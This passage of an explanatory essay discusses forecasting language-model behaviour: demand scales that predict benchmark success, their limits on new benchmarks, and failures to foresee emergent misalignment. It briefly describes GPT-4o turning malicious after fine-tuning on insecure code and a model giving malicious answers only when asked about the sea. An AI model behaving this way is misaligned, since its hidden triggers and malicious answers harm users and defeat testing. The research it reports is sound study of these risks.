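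A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model scored 90.5%. On a much harder set of olympiad problems, with demands around 4 and 5, it scored 13.3%. The scales also explain why the model did slightly worse on a benchmark called GPQA than on an easier olympiad set. GPQA demands less reasoning than that set but also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

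The researchers trained a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models to forecast which questions that language model would answer correctly. They trained each one on the demand levels of past questions and whether the language model had answered them correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave the detailed results in a preprint of the same title. They measured how often the forecast gave a question the language model answered correctly a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect forecasts would score 1. The table compares the demand scales with two methods that used the text of the questions directly. Its averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

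| Questions to forecast | Demand scales | Fine-tuned language model | Average word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the scales predicted no better than a fine-tuned language model, though they took seconds to train instead of hundreds of hours. They did have an advantage on new benchmarks. A forecaster based on word vectors did no better than chance there, presumably because it had learned which topics a model was good at and not what made questions hard. The scales' predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

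Even so, the scales' advantage over guessing shrank by about a quarter when they were applied to new benchmarks instead of familiar tasks. The score fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues think this happened mainly because their 20 benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and had too few questions hard enough for the best models. They expect more varied questions to fix this, which is plausible but untested.

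These forecasts are not comparable with those about emergent misalignment, because Zhou and colleagues predicted only whether a fixed model would answer a question correctly, not the content of a wrong answer or how further training would change the model's character. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models by their method, yet training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code produced surprising misalignment. Someone could have known exactly which science questions it would answer correctly without expecting this result.

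### Unknown concepts and other causes

In CoinRun and the experiments with odd training data, the forecasts failed mainly because nobody knew which concept a system would apply. The concepts themselves (the end of a level, the nineteenth century, a malicious character) were familiar. None of these failures has been traced to a distinction that people could not grasp, although methods that begin with named traits would probably miss such a distinction.

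Other failures have more ordinary explanations. Some of Ye and colleagues' datasets produced their side effect in one training run but not in another, so no description of the data could have predicted both results. In Betley and colleagues' work, the results also depended on the strength of the model. A developer who tested insecure code on a weak model would have found hardly anything wrong and might have expected GPT-4.1 to be safe. The wording and format of questions explain much of the remaining variation, and some apparent changes in behaviour may be artefacts of the judge or the length of the answers.

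These causes can also combine. When a model gives malicious answers only to questions about the sea, its concept of a malicious character explains the content of those answers, but the training data and the wording of the question determine when they appear. Knowing the concept would help a tester recognise the danger, but would not by itself reveal which word triggers it.

These experiments tested only learned systems, so they cannot show whether learned systems are harder or easier to predict than hand-coded ones. A fair comparison would need one system of each kind, doing the same task about equally well. For example, one could train a network on past computer orders that XCON handled, then ask the people who knew each system best to predict its mistakes on a new line of products. The forecasters would also need equal time to study their systems, because engineers had seven years to get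 to know XCON, while the experts in Ye and colleagues' study typically spent less than three minutes on each dataset.
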